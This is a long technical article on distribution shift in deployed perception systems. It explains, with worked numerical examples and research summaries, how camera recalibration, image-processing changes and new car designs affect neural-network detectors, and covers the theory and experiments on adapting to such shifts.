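# Distribution shift in deployed perception systems: recalibrated sensors and changing product designs

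## How images in use come to differ from training images

A perception system is software that identifies things in sensor readings, such as cars, lane markings or suspicious patches on a breast scan. Most current systems use neural networks, which engineers train on large collections of images that people have labelled with the right answers. Those images come from particular cameras and show the objects that existed at the time. After the system's release, both cameras and objects continue to change. Distribution shift, or domain shift, is a difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the data the system receives in use.

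Suppose a workshop recalibrates a car's front camera, and reds afterwards come out slightly more orange. The driver probably wouldn't notice, but every image the car's software now receives differs slightly from the images it was trained on. Or suppose the camera stays the same, but a manufacturer releases an electric car with a smooth panel in place of the grille. People can easily tell it is a car, but the training images include no car with that front, and more of these cars are on the road each year.

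Whether such a change matters depends on what the software does with an image. An object detector converts an image's pixel values into boxes, each with a class ("car", "pedestrian") and a score between 0 and 1. The system acts only on boxes that score above a chosen operating threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the system still acts on a nearby car whose score falls from 0.93 to 0.88, but it ignores a distant, half-hidden car whose score falls from 0.52 to 0.47. A small change in the images can therefore remove some borderline detections while leaving most detections in place.

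### From light to pixel values

A long chain of processing separates the scene from the detector. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), a survey of phone cameras, describes the stages. Drawing on their work at the parts supplier Valeo, Yahiaoui, Horgan and colleagues describe much the same stages for car cameras in *Overview and Empirical Analysis of ISP Parameter Tuning for Visual Perception* (2019). The order of the stages varies somewhat between designs.

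Light first passes through the lens, which delivers less of it to the edges of the sensor than to the centre. Each light-sensitive cell sits under a red, green or blue filter and so records only one colour. The wavelengths that the filters pass depend on the make and model of the sensor. The raw reading consists of one number per cell.

The image signal processor (ISP), which may be hardware or software, then turns the raw readings into a finished image. It subtracts the black level, the small positive number that a sensor outputs even in darkness. It fills in defective cells from their neighbours and brightens the edges of the image, using a defect map and a correction mask made in the factory. It estimates the two missing colours at each pixel. White balance then scales the colour channels so that grey objects look grey under the current light. A three-by-three colour-correction matrix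 mixes the channels to convert the sensor's colours into standard ones. To find the matrix, engineers photograph a chart of known colours under several lamps and solve for the values that give the smallest colour error. libcamera's *Camera Tuning Guide* describes this procedure for an open-source camera system. Finally, a gamma curve spreads out the dark tones and squeezes the bright ones, and compression shrinks the file.

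Replacing a lens or sensor changes the image at the start of this chain. *Flat-field and colour correction for the Raspberry Pi camera module* (2019) describes a hobbyist camera whose first version brightened the edges of images using a fixed table made for one sensor and one lens. With a different lens, the same table would still correct for the original lens's darkening at the edges. Two sensors of the same model can also differ. Raspberry Pi's *Camera Algorithm and Tuning Guide* describes settings for an individual sensor's red and blue sensitivity, relative to the sensor the engineers used for tuning. Somebody would have to measure each sensor to fill them in, although according to the guide the values are normally close enough to 1.0 to make little difference.

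Software updates can change images later in the pipeline by retuning the image signal processor (ISP). Two manufacturers can buy the same ISP hardware and get different-looking images by tuning it differently. *Mobile Computational Photography* reports that makers sometimes sell one camera with more vivid colours in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America, so even cameras of the same model can produce different images. In cars, one ISP often serves both the driver's display and the vision software, and engineers tune it mainly for the display. Yahiaoui and colleagues warn that retuning an ISP after the vision software is finished will probably hurt that software, because the retuning is done without checking the software's performance. They consider white balance critical for tasks that use colour, such as recognising traffic lights or telling yellow lane markings from white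 ones under sodium street lamps. They also expect neural networks to cope better than older methods if the training images were varied enough, though experiments are needed to determine how much better.

### One pixel, two gains

A worked example shows how a recalibration turns red towards orange. The black level, colour matrix and gamma curve below come from the Raspberry Pi guide, which offers them as a simple sample that gives recognisable images from almost any sensor. The raw readings and the gains are invented. The guide sets the red gain by photographing a grey target: if the sensor reads half as much red as green there, the gain is 1/0.5 = 2.0. Suppose that a recalibration puts that ratio at 0.556 instead, which gives a gain of 1.8. The blue gain stays at 1.5, and the matrix computes

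new red = 2R − G

new green = −0.5R + 2G − 0.5B

new blue = −G + 2B

For one pixel on a red tail lamp, the values (red, green, blue) run as follows.

| Stage | Red gain 2.0 | Red gain 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reading, scale 0–1023 | 234, 224, 144 | 234, 224, 144 |
| Minus black level of 64 | 170, 160, 80 | 170, 160, 80 |
| After white balance | 340, 160, 120 | 306, 160, 120 |
| After colour matrix | 520, 90, 80 | 452, 107, 80 |
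| After gamma, scale 0–255 | 219, 81, 74 | 210, 92, 74 |

The pixel's hue moves from 3 degrees to 8 on the colour wheel, where pure red is at 0 degrees and orange at about 30. The recalibration changed only the red gain, but green also rises by 19% at the matrix stage because the matrix subtracts half of the red from the green. Objects that aren't red change too. A grey patch of road that used to leave the matrix as (200, 200, 200) now leaves it as (160, 210, 200), with a blue-green tint.

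A real camera may correct part of this. Many cameras estimate the white balance from the images they take, and a method that assumes the scene averages to grey, as libcamera's does, would cancel a uniform loss of red. Raspberry Pi's main method instead searches among lamp colours that engineers measured beforehand and departs only slightly from them, so an error in those measurements can remain in the finished picture. An error in the colour matrix can remain with either method.

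### The meanings of "calibration"

The recalibration in this example is photometric, meaning it resets how a sensor turns light into pixel values. Geometric recalibration re-estimates a camera's position, direction and lens parameters. For instance, software needs the spacing and directions of a pair of cameras to compute distances from their images. The images change if a camera shifts on its mount. Correcting only the stored parameters changes the computed distances but not the raw images.

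If scores have drifted down since a camera update, an operator can adjust the operating threshold instead of the sensor. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.45, for example, can recover the lost detections, but it risks more false alarms. Some sources also call threshold adjustment "recalibration".

A detector's confidence scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the boxes it scores at 0.8 are correct. This is separate from camera calibration, so the scores can be badly calibrated even when the camera is perfectly calibrated. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) note in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that neural networks are typically poorly calibrated without an explicit correction, and that the correction works less well on data unlike the training data.

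### Distribution shift in symbols

Write x for an image and y for the right answer. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives how often each combination of image and answer occurs. Distribution shift means that p(x, y) in training differs from p(x, y) in use, and there are two ways of splitting it up that help to locate the difference:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of an answer given an image, and p(x | y) is the probability of an image given an answer.

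In covariate shift, the distribution of images p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays fixed, so any given image still has the same correct label. The standard example is a network trained on daytime images and used at night.

In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays fixed, so the classes look the same but occur in new proportions. The book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* explains that if the new proportions are known, the remedy is simply to keep p(x | y) and put the new p(y) into Bayes' rule. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of cars and lorries rates a blurred shape as equally likely to be either. At a port where lorries make up 80% of the traffic, the same shape is a lorry with probability 0.8.

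In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so a label that was once correct for an image becomes wrong even though the image is the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls this the most severe form of shift and lists revised diagnostic criteria as one cause. In driving, an example would be a decision to stop labelling electric scooter riders as pedestrians.

The recalibrated camera and the grille-less car both cause approximately covariate shifts. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) classify a closely related case as covariate shift, in which a car designed for American roads is imported to Britain, where the types of vehicle differ. But if a recalibration gives a red lamp the pixel values that an amber lamp used to have, the correct label for those values changes, and the shift is no longer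 purely covariate. Classification in the literature is also inconsistent. Hodge and colleagues list a changed camera angle as a cause of semantic shift, their term for changes in the labels, although seeing a pedestrian from a new angle doesn't change the pedestrian's label.

Research on medical imaging separates the two opening cases more precisely by adding a hidden variable z, the thing in front of the sensor, and treating the image as x = f(z). *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes acquisition shift as a change in the function f, which is what happens when a camera is recalibrated. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) distinguishes this from manifestation shift, in which f stays the same but the target condition y takes a different physical form, so p(z | y) changes. A car without a grille is the equivalent on the road. A detector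 receives only x, so it can't directly observe whether f or p(z | y) has changed.

### Sensor, appearance and scene

Driving research divides shifts in a similar way. *Domain generalization of 3D semantic segmentation in autonomous driving* (Sanchez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2022) studies networks that assign a class to every point recorded by LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. It distinguishes three kinds of shift. Sensor shift comes from the resolution, mounting, technology and model of the sensor. Appearance shift occurs when objects of the same kind look different, such as cars of other sizes or trees that have lost their leaves. Scene shift occurs when different kinds of object are present, as when a car leaves a city with traffic lights for a motorway without them. The recalibrated camera is a case of sensor shift, and the car without a grille is a case of appearance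 shift.

This division can be partly tested. To isolate sensor shift, Sanchez and colleagues removed every other laser beam from a standard dataset, leaving the streets and cars unchanged. They scored six networks by mean intersection over union, which is the overlap of predicted and true regions divided by the total they cover together, averaged over classes. Five networks lost between 5 and 8 points out of 100. The sixth, which flattens the laser points into an image, lost 20. Appearance and scene shift were harder to separate because the datasets that kept the sensor roughly constant varied both at once.

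Besides distance, a LiDAR reports reflectivity, which is how strongly a surface returns the beam. Sanchez and colleagues cite a firmware change on one commercial model as a reason to distrust reflectivity values. They trained the networks with and without reflectivity. Without it, every network scored between 1.5 and 6 points lower on data from the original sensor. On a dataset from another sensor and another country, all six scored higher without it, three of them by 6 points or more and the rest by a point or less. The comparison does not test the firmware change itself, but it shows that an input that improves performance on data from the original sensor can reduce it on data collected elsewhere with a different sensor.

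### The safety engineers' list

Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the car supplier Bosch, approach the same problems through safety engineering. They list fourteen "safety concerns", meaning sources of weakness in a neural network. When a condition on the road triggers a weakness, the network gives a wrong output and the car may behave dangerously. The term "operational design domain" in their list means the set of conditions for which a driving system is built.

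| Source | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Open world | Limits on specifying the operational design domain; insufficient coverage of it; distributional shift over time |
| Data preparation | Leakage between training and test data; poor labels; data biases; domain mismatch |
| Nature of neural networks | Idiosyncrasies of model building; difficulty of quantifying uncertainty; brittleness; incomprehensibility |
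| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation; performance measures that ignore safety; unknown predictions in rare cases |

Abrecht and colleagues list distribution shift under two headings. Domain mismatch covers differences caused by how developers capture, process and supply the data, such as using another camera or normalising pixel values differently. Distributional shift over time covers changes in the world, such as seasons, fashions and new technologies. A car without a grille clearly falls under the second heading. A recalibrated camera fits domain mismatch best, but not neatly, since Abrecht and colleagues count the ageing of sensors as shift over time.

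They accept the overlap but keep the two entries apart because a changing context lies outside the technical system and beyond its engineers' control. A manufacturer can decide when to send out a camera update and can test the detector on the new images beforehand, but it cannot decide when a competitor redesigns the front of a car.

### Mild shifts and extreme inputs

Both opening cases are mild shifts, meaning small, persistent changes that leave the image recognisable and the task the same. An extreme input lies far from anything in the training data. Examples are pure noise, the output of a camera blinded by the sun, and an object of an unknown kind. The common term "out-of-distribution" does not distinguish mild shifts from extreme inputs. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses it whenever the joint distributions differ at all, which includes the slightly orange reds. *Taxonomy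 of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) uses it for samples whose labels lie wholly outside those the model learned, such as a character from a different alphabet.

This shift can occur inside the operational design domain, so the domain's limits do not mark it either. Hodge and colleagues point out that a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a car developed for Europe, whereas a rare European sign is inside the domain but may still be missing from what the model learned. The grille-less car is like the rare sign, because it drives on the roads the system was built for.

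Mild and extreme shifts differ in degree. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023), for example, adds increasing amounts of random noise to images. Faint noise is a mild shift and overwhelming noise produces an extreme input, but the series itself does not determine where one becomes the other. The paper ranks severity only within a single type of change, so it gives no common scale for comparing a five-degree hue shift with a missing grille.

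The risk of error depends on how long images keep differing from the training images, as well as how much they differ. Abrecht and colleagues observe that a network may well give the right answer for an image unlike any it was trained on, but a continuous supply of such images makes mistakes more likely. A recalibrated camera alters every frame until somebody recalibrates it again, whereas a blinded camera may recover within seconds.

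## What theory says about small and large shifts

A simple model is enough to compare a small, lasting shift with a large, rare one. Suppose a detector turns each image into a single reading. Readings average 0 for images of empty road and 4 for images with a car. Within each class they follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the two classes are equally common. The detector reports a car whenever the reading exceeds 2. An image of empty road causes a false alarm when its reading is more than two standard deviations above average, which happens 2.28% of the time. By symmetry, the detector also misses 2.28% of cars.

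Now let a recalibration add the same offset to every reading while the threshold stays at 2.

| Offset | False alarms | Misses | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.28% | 2.28% | 2.28% |
| 0.1 | 2.87% | 1.79% | 2.33% |
| 0.5 | 6.68% | 0.62% | 3.65% |
| 1 | 15.87% | 0.13% | 8.00% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

An offset of 0.5 moves only the readings that used to lie between 1.5 and 2 across the threshold, which are 3% of the total. Some of them belong to cars that the detector used to miss, so the mean error rises by only 1.4 points. For very small offsets, the new false alarms and the recovered misses almost cancel because the threshold started in its best position, and the mean error grows with the square of the offset. False alarms alone grow faster. An offset of 0.1 raises them by a quarter but barely changes the mean error.

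The offset does not change the order of the readings. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen car image scores higher than a randomly chosen empty-road image, is 99.8% both before and after the recalibration. Moving the threshold to 2.5 restores both error rates exactly. Researchers have also adjusted the threshold in breast-screening software after equipment changes.

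An offset of 10 makes the detector report a car in every image, so it is wrong about every empty road. A threshold of 12 would fix this if the sensor's output had no upper limit, but real sensors have one. If the limit here is 6, nearly every reading becomes 6 whatever the scene, and no threshold can separate the classes.

In real networks, as with the readings far from the threshold, some inputs can shift slightly without changing the answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a mathematical account of deep learning, states that if the right class outscores every other class at all points within some distance of an image, no change smaller than that distance alters the answer. Checking this condition exactly is computationally hard, so certification methods check a simpler region that contains every output the network could produce for inputs within that distance.

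### Counting errors

A million images is about nine hours of video at 30 frames a second. The detector makes 22,750 errors on them before the recalibration and about 36,510 after an offset of 0.5, roughly 13,760 more. If extreme inputs, with an error rate of 50%, occur once in 100,000 images, a million images include ten of them, which cause about 5 errors. Extreme inputs would have to make up nearly 3% of all images to add as many errors as the small offset does.

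This count treats all errors as equally bad. The two totals would do equal harm only if an error on an extreme input were more than 2,700 times as harmful as one caused by the offset. That is possible, since a one-frame false alarm may have no effect and a missed car may cause a crash.

The direction of the shift matters too. If a miss does ten times the harm of a false alarm, an offset of +0.5 roughly halves the total harm, because it removes misses, while an offset of −0.5 multiplies it by 2.7. (A designer with those costs should have set the threshold near 1.4 from the start, and then an offset either way would do harm.)

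The count also doesn't reflect how errors cluster. A distant car that falls below the threshold in one frame will often do so in the next, and the sun can blind a camera for several seconds. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame can make up for an isolated miss more easily than a long run of misses. If the system recognises an extreme input, it can slow down or hand over to the driver, but it won't do this for a shift that nobody has noticed.

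### When a reading changes its meaning

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a reading x comes from a car is 1/(1 + e^(8−4x)) before the recalibration and 1/(1 + e^(10−4x)) after an offset of 0.5. A reading of 2.25 came from a car 73% of the time before the recalibration and 27% of the time after it. For every reading between 2 and 2.5, the best answer changes from "car" to "not a car". If x is this single reading, the recalibration is not a covariate shift, because p(y | x) has changed.

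A shift that is small in each pixel can be large for the whole image. If 10,000 pixels vary independently, each with standard deviation 1, adding 0.5 to all of them moves their average by 50 standard deviations, because the average has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The old camera would practically never have produced such an image, so the old data contain no label for it that could conflict with the new one. The separation is weaker in practice because real pixels vary together and real scenes differ in brightness. Still, the closer a recalibration is to a covariate shift, the less the new images overlap with the old ones, and methods for handling covariate shift depend on that overlap.

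### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one distribution, the source, can be expected to do well on another, the target. Let H be the set of rules that a learner can choose from, such as all possible thresholds. For every rule h in H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d(HΔH) + λ

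The source error is the error rate on data like the training data. The divergence d(HΔH) is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree on source data and how often they disagree on target data. It can be estimated without labels. The last term, λ, is the lowest total of source and target error that any single rule in H can reach. If λ is large, no rule in H does well on both distributions, so training on the source cannot be expected to produce a good rule for the target.

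To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that reaches λ. On target data, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

For the offset of 0.5, with H as the set of all thresholds, the three terms are 2.3%, 9.9% and 5.2%. They add up to a bound of 17.4%, while the true error is 3.65%. For the offset of 10, the bound is 154%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

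Most of the excess comes from taking the largest gap over all pairs of rules. In the example, the pair with the largest gap disagrees about readings below 0.25, which the detector treats as empty road and almost always gets right. The problem is worse with neural networks. Ben-David and colleagues show that a closely related divergence can be estimated by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. If a network can perfectly distinguish tinted images from untinted ones, the divergence reaches its maximum and the bound exceeds 100%, whether or not the tint affects the recognition of cars.

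Estimating the divergence from a limited sample adds another term that grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible H is. For thresholds, which have a VC dimension of 1, the term is about 2 percentage points with a million unlabelled images from each camera. With a VC dimension of one million, it would be over 2,000 points.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 bounds of this type and found that none of the original papers had computed its bound in full. They then computed four bounds for neural networks on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, under conditions chosen to be favourable. All four exceeded 100%, too high to be informative. Some became informative when the researchers used part of the training data to train a rough first version of the network, then measured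 the finished network's complexity by its distance from that version. Theory can therefore give usable guarantees for simple tasks, but only with extra work and with assumptions about the shift that unlabelled data cannot confirm.

Newer bounds avoid the search over all pairs of models. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) keeps the deployed model fixed and looks for a second model, the critic, that agrees with it on source data and disagrees with it on target data. The source error plus the largest increase in disagreement from source to target bounds the target error, provided that the deployed model's disagreement with the true labels increases no more than its disagreement with the worst critic. In the example this gives 9.1%, about half the older bound but still two and a half times the true error.

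The guarantee depends on finding the worst critic. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the training objectives in earlier work can fail to find it even with unlimited data. The computed bound can then look tight but be too low to be valid. Their own objective found a more adversarial critic in almost 80% of the cases they tested.

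### Reweighting the training data

If only the mix of images changes, the training data may already be enough to predict the new error rate. Let w(x) = p_target(x)/p_source(x), which says how much more common an image is in use than in training. When p(y | x) is the same in both,

target error = average over source data of w(x) × (1 if the model is wrong on x, otherwise 0)

Importance weighting uses training images to estimate a network's error rate in use. Suppose that 10% of training images and 40% of images in use show night scenes, and that the network makes errors on 2% of day images and 10% of night images. Its average error on the training mix is 2.8%. Giving each night image a weight of 4 and each day image a weight of 2/3 raises the average to 5.2%, which is the error rate in use. Developers can apply the same weights during training, so that mistakes on night images count for more.

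The method needs overlapping support, meaning that every image that can occur in use must have had some chance of occurring in training. A car without a grille fails this condition because there is no training image of one to weight more heavily. Where overlap is thin, a few images receive enormous weights and the estimate depends on them. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the resulting instability in small samples. One common response is to temper the weights by raising them to a power. Even the offset of 0.5 in the example gives weights with no upper limit, rising from about 6.5 at a reading of 8 to about 48 at a reading of 12. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) develops estimates for this situation.

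For photographs, the weights are also hard to compute. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) explains that computing them requires the joint distribution of all the pixels in both sets, which was too difficult even to approximate in its experiments. One can instead compute weights from a small number of learned features. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026), a method of this kind had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six synthetic and real datasets. This approach works only if the features keep everything in the image that is relevant to the label.

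Importance weighting also gives the wrong answer for the recalibrated detector, because it assumes that a reading still means what it used to. For an offset of 0.5, it predicts an error of about 2.9%, but the true error is 3.65%. Retraining with the weights leaves the threshold at 2, because 2 would be the best threshold for any mix of readings if their meanings hadn't changed. Subtracting 0.5 from each reading corrects the offset.

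### Sensor changes and new designs

A sensor change that software can reverse is called invertible. Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, use the term "measurement shift" for changes that a network can overcome by recovering its old features rather than learning new ones. Their method stores a histogram of each feature before release. After the shift, it retrains the network's feature extractor until the feature histograms for new, unlabelled images match the stored ones, and it leaves the final classifier unchanged. In the one-number example, the histogram has humps at 0 and 4. The recalibration moves them to 0.5 and 4.5, and moving them back reverses the change without needing labels.

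Such matching can go wrong if the traffic changes. If the share of images with a car rises from 50% to 62.5%, the average reading also rises by 0.5, although the sensor has not changed. Matching only the average would then introduce an error. The full histogram distinguishes a traffic change from a sensor change here, because a traffic change alters the height of the humps without moving them, but the features of a real network rarely separate so cleanly.

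Clipping and noise limit what software can reverse. Once two brightness levels have both reached the sensor's maximum, no later processing can distinguish them. This loss is harmless if both levels lie far on the same side of the threshold, but not if the difference between them was what identified the car. If a new sensor halves every signal and then adds electronic noise with standard deviation 0.5, doubling the readings restores the averages to 0 and 4 but also doubles the added noise. The lowest achievable error still rises from 2.3% to 7.9%.

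A new car design can change the readings even when the sensor works as before. Suppose the detector relies heavily on grilles, so that cars without one give readings that average 1.5 instead of 4. It then misses 69% of them. The AUC for distinguishing these cars from empty road falls from 99.8% to 86%, so the ranking has also got worse. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would still miss 23% of them and cause false alarms on 23% of empty roads. If one car in twenty has the new design, the detector makes about 16,700 extra misses per million images at the original threshold, somewhat more than the total from the recalibration. That number grows as the design spreads.

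The average of 1.5 is invented. A network that also uses wheels, windows and outline might give the new car a reading close to 4, in which case the design change would hardly matter. Calculations on the old images cannot settle this, because none of those images shows which features the network uses when the grille is missing. Testing it requires images of the new design, and if the network fails on them, retraining usually requires labelled ones. Eastwood and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that when a model has relied on a shortcut that the new images lack, restoring its old features does not restore its performance.

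### Confidence far from the training data

A network can be highly confident about extreme inputs even though nothing in training constrained its output there. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As a result, almost any input whose values are all multiplied by a growing factor eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the top class's lead over the others grows linearly with the factor, and the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, converts this lead into a confidence that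 approaches 100%.

The one-number detector behaves the same way. At a reading of 10, its formula gives "car" a probability that differs from 1 by about one part in a hundred trillion. With an offset of 10, it misclassifies half the images while assigning a probability close to 1 to its answer on every image.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. They also tested a network trained on small photographs in ten classes, multiplying random noise by the smallest factor that produced 99.9% confidence, typically about 8. After they clipped the results to the valid range, the network's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of the images. At that factor, clipping leaves nearly 90% of pixel values at the maximum, so the images look more like overexposed photographs than ordinary static. For noise that they smoothed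 but did not scale up, the network's average confidence was 83%, compared with 95% for normal test images.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, reported instead that models' outputs tended to move towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. They observed this across eight datasets of images and text. The constant was close to the best guess possible without using the input. For a classifier, that guess is the share of each class in the training labels, so its confidence falls.

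They traced this to the network's layers, each of which multiplies its input by learned weights and adds a learned constant. Training tunes the weights to a few patterns common in the training images. An unfamiliar image matches these patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants determine the output. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) supports this account. In that paper, a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles mapped pictures of house numbers near the zero point of its feature space.

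The two results are compatible because they concern different ways of being far from the data. Unfamiliar content weakens the network's signal, while larger input values strengthen it. In a two-class task, for example, a typical training image might give the top class a lead of 5, which the softmax turns into 99.3% confidence. If a strange picture activates the learned patterns only a fifth as strongly, the lead falls to 1 and the confidence to 73%, which is the effect that Kang and colleagues observed. If the network's constants are negligible, multiplying the strange picture's pixel values by 8 raises the lead to 8 and the confidence to 99.97%, in line with the theorem of Hein and colleagues.

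An image within the valid pixel range can move a network's outputs toward the constant or away from it. Kang and colleagues found that images they had altered to fool a network were an exception to their rule, producing stronger signals and moving the outputs away from the constant. Speckled noise had the same effects in a network that estimates age from faces. The network gave higher ages as the noise increased, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

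Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) analysed networks of unlimited width in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. Layer normalisation rescales the values within a layer to a standard spread. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. A single normalisation step anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every input. One of the paper's motivating examples is a robot arm whose camera records brighter pixels than any in training. But a bounded output can still be a confident one, since a lead of 8 is enough for 99.97% confidence. Normalisation also does not seem to cause the return to a constant, because Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in networks with and without it.

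Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, conclude that each side is right in its own setting. They expect outputs to grow without limit in networks that predict an unrestricted number from a few inputs, and to settle at a constant in networks with many inputs and normalisation. They correctly add that class probabilities cannot grow without limit, but the problem that Hein and colleagues found remains, because the probability of one class can approach 1 while the scores behind it keep growing.

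A constant output may not be a sensible guess. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that networks with sigmoid or tanh units, whose outputs level off, approach a constant at the edge of the training range. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on x² between −3 and 3, where the function averages 3. Beyond that range, the network's output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

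A system that reverts to the best constant guess becomes cautious only if that guess is cautious. Kang and colleagues compared two models on a task that gave 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, naming a class blindly scores −3.5 on average, so declining is the best constant guess. A model trained to predict these scores therefore reverted to declining as images became less like those in its training data. A standard classifier, which had no option to decline in training, kept naming classes.

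Rocha and colleagues did not test object detectors, but the same reasoning suggests that a detector could miss a strange object entirely. Most of the candidate boxes that a detector scores in training contain only background, so its best constant guess is that nothing is there, and it would draw no box around the object. Rocha and colleagues consider the return to a constant in some respects more dangerous than a wild output, because a plausible output arouses less suspicion. An empty road is a highly plausible output for a car's detector, so this error could be hard to notice.

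## Experiments that change colour response and image processing

Road images taken before and after a camera is recalibrated also differ in traffic and weather, so comparing them does not isolate the camera's effect. Researchers can isolate it by processing one stored image in several ways and giving every version to the same network. The objects and their correct labels stay the same, so any difference in the network's output must come from the processing.

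### Wrong white balance

Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, tested what happens when a camera misjudges the colour of the light. A camera set for an orange household bulb removes orange from the picture, so a daylight scene comes out blue. People often discard such photographs, so the web image collections used to train networks contain few of them.

It was difficult to produce the wrong colours realistically because a camera makes further nonlinear changes to colour and tone after white balance. Scaling the red values of a finished photograph therefore does not give the picture that the camera would have produced with a different red gain. Afifi and Brown started from 1,797 photographs, each with one correct version and ten others rendered for five colour temperatures between 2850 and 7500 kelvin in two photographic styles. For each of the ten, they fitted a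 formula that computes the altered colours from nine terms: the correct red, green and blue values, their squares and their pairwise products. To alter a new image, they looked up the 25 reference photographs with the most similar colours and averaged their formulas, giving the closest matches the most weight.

They applied this method to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and gave the resulting 491,010 pictures to six networks trained on the ordinary images.

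| Network | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | −11.2 |
| VGG-16 | −10.4 |
| VGG-19 | −10.2 |
| GoogLeNet | −10.7 |
| ResNet-50 | −11.1 |
| ResNet-101 | −10.9 |

The ResNets (2015) make far fewer errors on ordinary photographs than AlexNet (2012), but incorrect white balance reduced their accuracy about as much as it reduced AlexNet's.

Each figure is an average over ten versions of every image, and some versions differ from the original much more than others. According to Afifi and Brown, one of the five temperatures usually looks close to correct. The strongest colour casts therefore probably cause a drop of well over 11 points and the weakest a much smaller one.

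Segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, lost less accuracy. On 20,000 altered images from ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, DilatedNet lost 2.3 points of intersection over union (IoU) and RefineNet lost 3.1. The share of pixels they labelled correctly fell by 2.4 and 2.6 points, respectively.

### Training on wrong colours

Developers can correct the colours of incoming images before the network receives them, or augment the training data with wrongly coloured images. Afifi and Brown lacked the resources to retrain on ImageNet, so they compared these remedies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

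| Network and dataset | Original images, ordinary training | Altered images, ordinary training | Altered images, augmented training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNet, CIFAR-10 | 79.9% | 65.5% | 78.6% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 79.7% | 88.9% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 76.8% | 52.6% | 67.0% |

Augmentation recovered about 90% of SmallNet's loss and 60 to 70% of AlexNet's. It also lowered AlexNet's accuracy on correctly balanced images, by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. A cruder augmentation, which shifts the red, green and blue channels at random, recovered 7.5 points for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.2 for the realistic one. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on varied colours, whether or not a camera would produce them.

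This test favours the realistic augmentation, because the same method generated the training and test images. Afifi and Brown acknowledged the problem and ran a second test on 518 raw photographs, which they rendered with Adobe's raw converter at different colour temperatures. In this second test, AlexNet scored 79.2% with automatic white balance and 73.4% with the varied settings, a loss of 5.8 points. After augmented training it scored 79.9% and 78.8%, a loss of 1.1 points. Correcting the colours of the incoming images, without retraining, raised the original network's score on the varied settings from 73.4% to 77.2%.

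### Which processing steps matter

A recalibration usually changes a few numbers within the ISP. In *ISP4ML*, Hansen, Vilkin and colleagues (2019) switched stages on and off in a software model of an ISP to find out how much each one contributes. Nobody had kept the raw sensor data for ImageNet, so they approximated it by running the stages in reverse: undoing the gamma curve, mixing the colours, unbalancing the channels, discarding two of the three colours at each pixel and adding noise.

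A separate network was trained on each kind of image, so the comparison measures how much a processing stage helps a network trained with it, not the effect of changing that stage after release. Full processing improved the accuracy of MobileNets, a family of small networks for phones, by an average of 7.0 points over raw images. Larger networks benefited less, with gains of 3.6 points for ResNet-50 and 2.3 for ResNet-101.

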